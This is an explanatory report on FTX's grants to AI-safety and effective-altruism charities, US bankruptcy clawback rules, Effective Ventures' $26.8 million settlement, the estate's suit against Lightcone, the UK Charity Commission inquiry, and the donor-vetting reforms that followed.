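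In its June 2022 update, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth $20 million, or about twelve times what the Thiel Foundation has given MIRI in total. The table shows the main AI recipients of FTX money and includes payments that came to light later.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Not stated |
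| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | Offices and online forums for AI-safety researchers |
| Cornell University | $1.5 million | Lionel Levine's theoretical work on aligning AI with human aims |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1 million | Research on AI policy and skilled immigration |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A summer course for up to 100 students |
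| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | Repeating a survey of AI experts' forecasts |

The figure for the Center for AI Safety comes from a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The center ran the ML Safety Scholars course, so the figure may include the grant for that course.

The fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets for making grants, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved the grants they chose within 72 hours. It checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. Nobody expected grant recipients to examine FTX, and a student offered a few thousand dollars for the summer could hardly have done so.

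The $132 million is the total of the grants the fund had decided on, some of which it never paid. By September the total had passed $160 million. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried had been using customers' deposits to cover Alameda's spending and losses. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and he received a 25-year prison sentence, as Fortune (2024) reported.

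### How a bankruptcy estate reclaims a gift

A bankrupt company's assets form an estate, which its managers must collect and share among the people it owes. American law lets them undo some payments that the company made before it failed, which people call clawback. Otherwise a failing company could give away money that belonged to its creditors. For a gift from FTX, it works like this:

1. The bankruptcy filing sets the clock. For FTX that was 11 November 2022.
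2. The estate can demand back certain payments from the previous 90 days. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel warned recipients to expect such demands in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). These "preference" claims cover payments of existing debts, so they fit a grant that FTX had already promised better than a spontaneous gift.
3. The estate can also look back two years for what the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* calls fraudulent transfers. It can show that the company meant to cheat its creditors. Or it can show that the company got less than fair value for its money while it was insolvent, meaning that it owed more than it had. A donor gets nothing back for a gift, so the estate has only the insolvency left to prove.
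4. State laws often let the estate reach back about four years.
5. The estate must normally sue within two years of the filing, which for FTX meant by November 2024.

Under the provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Liability of transferee of avoided transfer*, a court can order the charity to repay the value of the donation even if the charity did nothing wrong and has already spent the money.

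A charity has few good defences. Someone who gave value in good faith can keep a matching amount, which protects a landlord or a supplier. But a charity's work benefits the people it serves and doesn't replace the donor's money. One reader of the Open Philanthropy lawyer's post suggested that the better reputation FTX gained from its donations might count as value. He called his own argument cynical, and a charity would be reluctant to make it in court.

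Congress created a second defence in 1998, after some courts had let bankruptcy estates take back donations from churches and charities, as the U.S. *House Report 105-556* (1998) explains. It protects a gift of up to 15% of the donor's annual income, or more if the donor usually gave that much. But the donor must be an individual, not a company, and the protection doesn't apply if the donor meant to defraud creditors. FTX's gifts came largely through companies and a foundation, and its founder was convicted of fraud.

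If a charity passes the money on, the estate can also pursue the next recipient, unless that person gave something of value for it in good faith and did not know that the original gift could be challenged. A researcher paid for agreed work might have this defence, but the charity that first received the money does not.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks the law is "kind of broken" for charities, and would extend the 1998 protection to gifts from companies and foundations. Another participant in the discussion replied that a charity at least gets some use out of the money, while the donor's victims get nothing, and that a looser rule would tempt failing companies to give away their remaining money. The reply is more persuasive in FTX's case, because much of the money had come from customers. However, the court approved a plan worth about $16 billion that offered most customers at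 least the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, which was more than people had expected in 2022.

### Effective Ventures pays back $26.8 million

Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* in December 2023 that the two charities had settled with the FTX estate for $26,786,503, which was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

| Charity | Received in 2018–2019 | Received in 2022 | Repaid |
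|---|---|---|---|
| American | About $2.7 million | $22.54 million | $22.54 million |
| British | Not in the settlement figures | $4.25 million | $4.25 million |
| **Both** | **About $2.7 million** | **$26.79 million** | **$26.79 million** |

The American charity repaid about 89% of everything it had received. Every payment in 2022 fell within the two-year period, so the charity had few grounds to contest those claims. The 2018 payments were more than four years old, and the estate would have struggled to prove that Alameda was already insolvent then. A commenter in a discussion started by Habryka suggested that the estate had dropped its weak claims in exchange for full payment of its strong ones. That fits the figures, though neither side has explained its reasoning.

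Effective Ventures said that the settlement money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew what it was for, so new donations would not fund the settlement. The British charity had set its FTX money aside soon after the collapse. It also got clearance from the National Crime Agency, which British organisations can seek when they suspect they hold criminal money.

Habryka says Lightcone had received around $4 million, all in 2022, and had spent or committed nearly all of it when FTX failed. In 2023, he asked Lightcone's two biggest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing bills. Lightcone offered FTX's estate about $700,000, a large part of its assets, but the estate refused. The estate sued Lightcone and its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality, on 13 May 2024, according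 to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The estate also claimed a $1 million property deposit that Habryka says Lightcone never owned.

Habryka admits he left some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023 because every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait. He now thinks that was "kind of a mistake". PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quotes the estate's complaint that the Center for AI Safety had refused to account voluntarily for the money it received, which is why the estate asked for a subpoena.

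Most charities avoided court. In 2024, a court-appointed examiner quoted in *FTX Examiner Report* found that FTX's companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and that the estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing. Effective Ventures' payment probably makes up more than a third of that. The estate's lawyers decided that the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth.

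As its deadline to sue approached in November 2024, the estate filed over thirty lawsuits within days, several of them against political committees and non-profits, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. Recipients it had not sued by then should now be safe unless they had agreed to extend the deadline, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains. In July 2025 the estate agreed to drop six suits over $28.75 million in political donations, Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd* reports. This doesn't show that the political groups did better by holding out than the charities did by settling, because the two sides may have reached private deals.

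### What the Charity Commission examined

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity on 19 December 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the money. It criticised how they had run the charity before the collapse:

- Beckstead's and MacAskill's double roles left it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time.
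- New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed.
- The charity gave trustees and staff no formal training on conflicts.
- It had financial rules but did not stick to them as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

The inquiry found no evidence that any conflict had gone unmanaged or that a trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Both men left the board during the inquiry. Effective Ventures (2024) quoted the finding on conflicts in its response. The Charity Commission's head of investigations said in a press release that the charity was "on a surer footing for the future".

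The inquiry examined how the charity protected its assets and governed itself, not whether the trustees should have distrusted Bankman-Fried. The investigation that Effective Ventures commissioned from the law firm Mintz does not settle that question either. After dozens of interviews, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but someone could have had good reason to distrust him without knowing about it. Effective Ventures has not published the details of the investigation, saying that doing so would expose confidences and waive legal privilege. The investigation and related legal work cost over $750,000.

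### The warnings from 2018

Some people who had worked with Bankman-Fried distrusted him four years before the collapse. In April 2018, Alameda's managers and about half its staff quit. One of them, co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, wrote after the bankruptcy that they had left partly over concerns about risk management and business ethics.

In March 2023 Time magazine reported that former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, and named MacAskill and Beckstead among those warned. The colleagues had complained that he was dishonest and refused ordinary business controls. They told Time that they had not foreseen fraud on such a scale. MacAskill declined to discuss his recollections with the magazine during the investigation.

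The warnings concerned honesty and controls, which matter a great deal when a donor runs a financial company. They were not evidence of theft, and successful founders often have bitter former colleagues. But Effective Ventures needed somebody without ties to FTX to hear the complaints and decide whether to investigate. The two trustees with the closest ties to Bankman-Fried were badly placed to do that.

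### What changed, and what was only promised

Robinson says that Effective Ventures made its reforms on its own initiative, before the regulator recommended anything. Some were in place when he wrote, and others were still planned.

| Area | Reported as done | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Donor checks | Background checks on anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, over $50,000; a list of donors to refuse | Independent projects to set their own limits |
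| Reserves | Minimum reserves and rules for projects running out of money | More controls that the auditors had asked for |
| Trustees | Both boards replaced entirely; formal reporting of conflicts | A five-member board for the Centre for Effective Altruism once independent |
| Structure | Some projects now independent charities | The remaining projects to leave, after which the sponsor would close |
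| Sharing the lessons | Robinson's long account of the reforms | Publishing the new policies "where feasible" |

The regulator confirmed that the British charity had strengthened its finance and legal teams and improved its policies. Robinson is the only source for the $50,000 limit and the list of refused donors, though he is more believable because he volunteers embarrassing details elsewhere. He says that in at least one case a project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. By then Effective Ventures had not returned any donation because of such a check.

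The new rules require trustees to declare a job with a funder but, as Robinson describes them, do not forbid it. Robinson had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, before he joined Effective Ventures. The field has so few large donors that experienced managers have often worked for one of them, so a strict ban would be hard to maintain.

### Checks that would catch Epstein, and checks that might catch FTX

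Epstein's crime was on the public record, but nobody could explain where his money came from. Bankman-Fried had a clean record and an apparently obvious source of wealth, which turned out to be fraudulent.

| Check | Epstein after 2008 | Bankman-Fried in early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the donor's name | Finds the conviction | Finds mostly admiring profiles |
| Commercial database of legal cases | Finds the conviction | Finds little or nothing |
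| Talking to former colleagues | Might help | Finds the 2018 walkout |
| Reading company accounts | Little use, since his income was obscure | Probably misses the fraud |

Robinson thinks even the new process would probably have missed the FTX fraud. The database Effective Ventures uses relies mostly on existing investigations and reports of misconduct. He suggests only an expert financial audit could have uncovered the fraud. Even an audit might have missed it, because accounting firms had passed the 2021 accounts of FTX's main exchange companies, and one of those firms later settled charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission over its work.

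A small charity therefore can't expect to detect a fraud like FTX's, but it can limit the damage by not spending promised money before it arrives and by holding back part of a large gift from a young company until the two-year period has passed. Waiting is hard for a research group that needs the money at once. A charity with reserves can also more easily refuse someone like Epstein. His gifts carried no comparable legal risk because his estate was solvent, so Harvard was not forced to give up the unspent money but chose to give it away.

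A charity that copied Effective Ventures' limit for automatic donor checks could have missed Epstein, even though searching for his name would have cost nothing. His largest payment towards Goertzel's work after the conviction was about $50,000, which would have triggered a check only if staff expected him to give more. Robinson warns other organisations against copying the limit, which was less than 0.1% of what Effective Ventures received in 2023. For comparison, 0.1% of MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser would be about $630. Even an institute with a handful of staff could look up everyone who gives $5,000. SENS needed a different kind of check in 2021, because thousands of separate donors were responding to one cryptocurrency promoter.

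MIRI's public donor list doesn't show whose money MIRI would refuse. It is unclear whether MIRI, Humanity+ or the AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conference, has written rules for checking donors. American charities don't have to adopt such rules, or report on their annual return whether they vet cash donors. The return includes questions about conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies, but its question about reviewing gifts appears only in a schedule for non-cash donations and covers only unusual ones.
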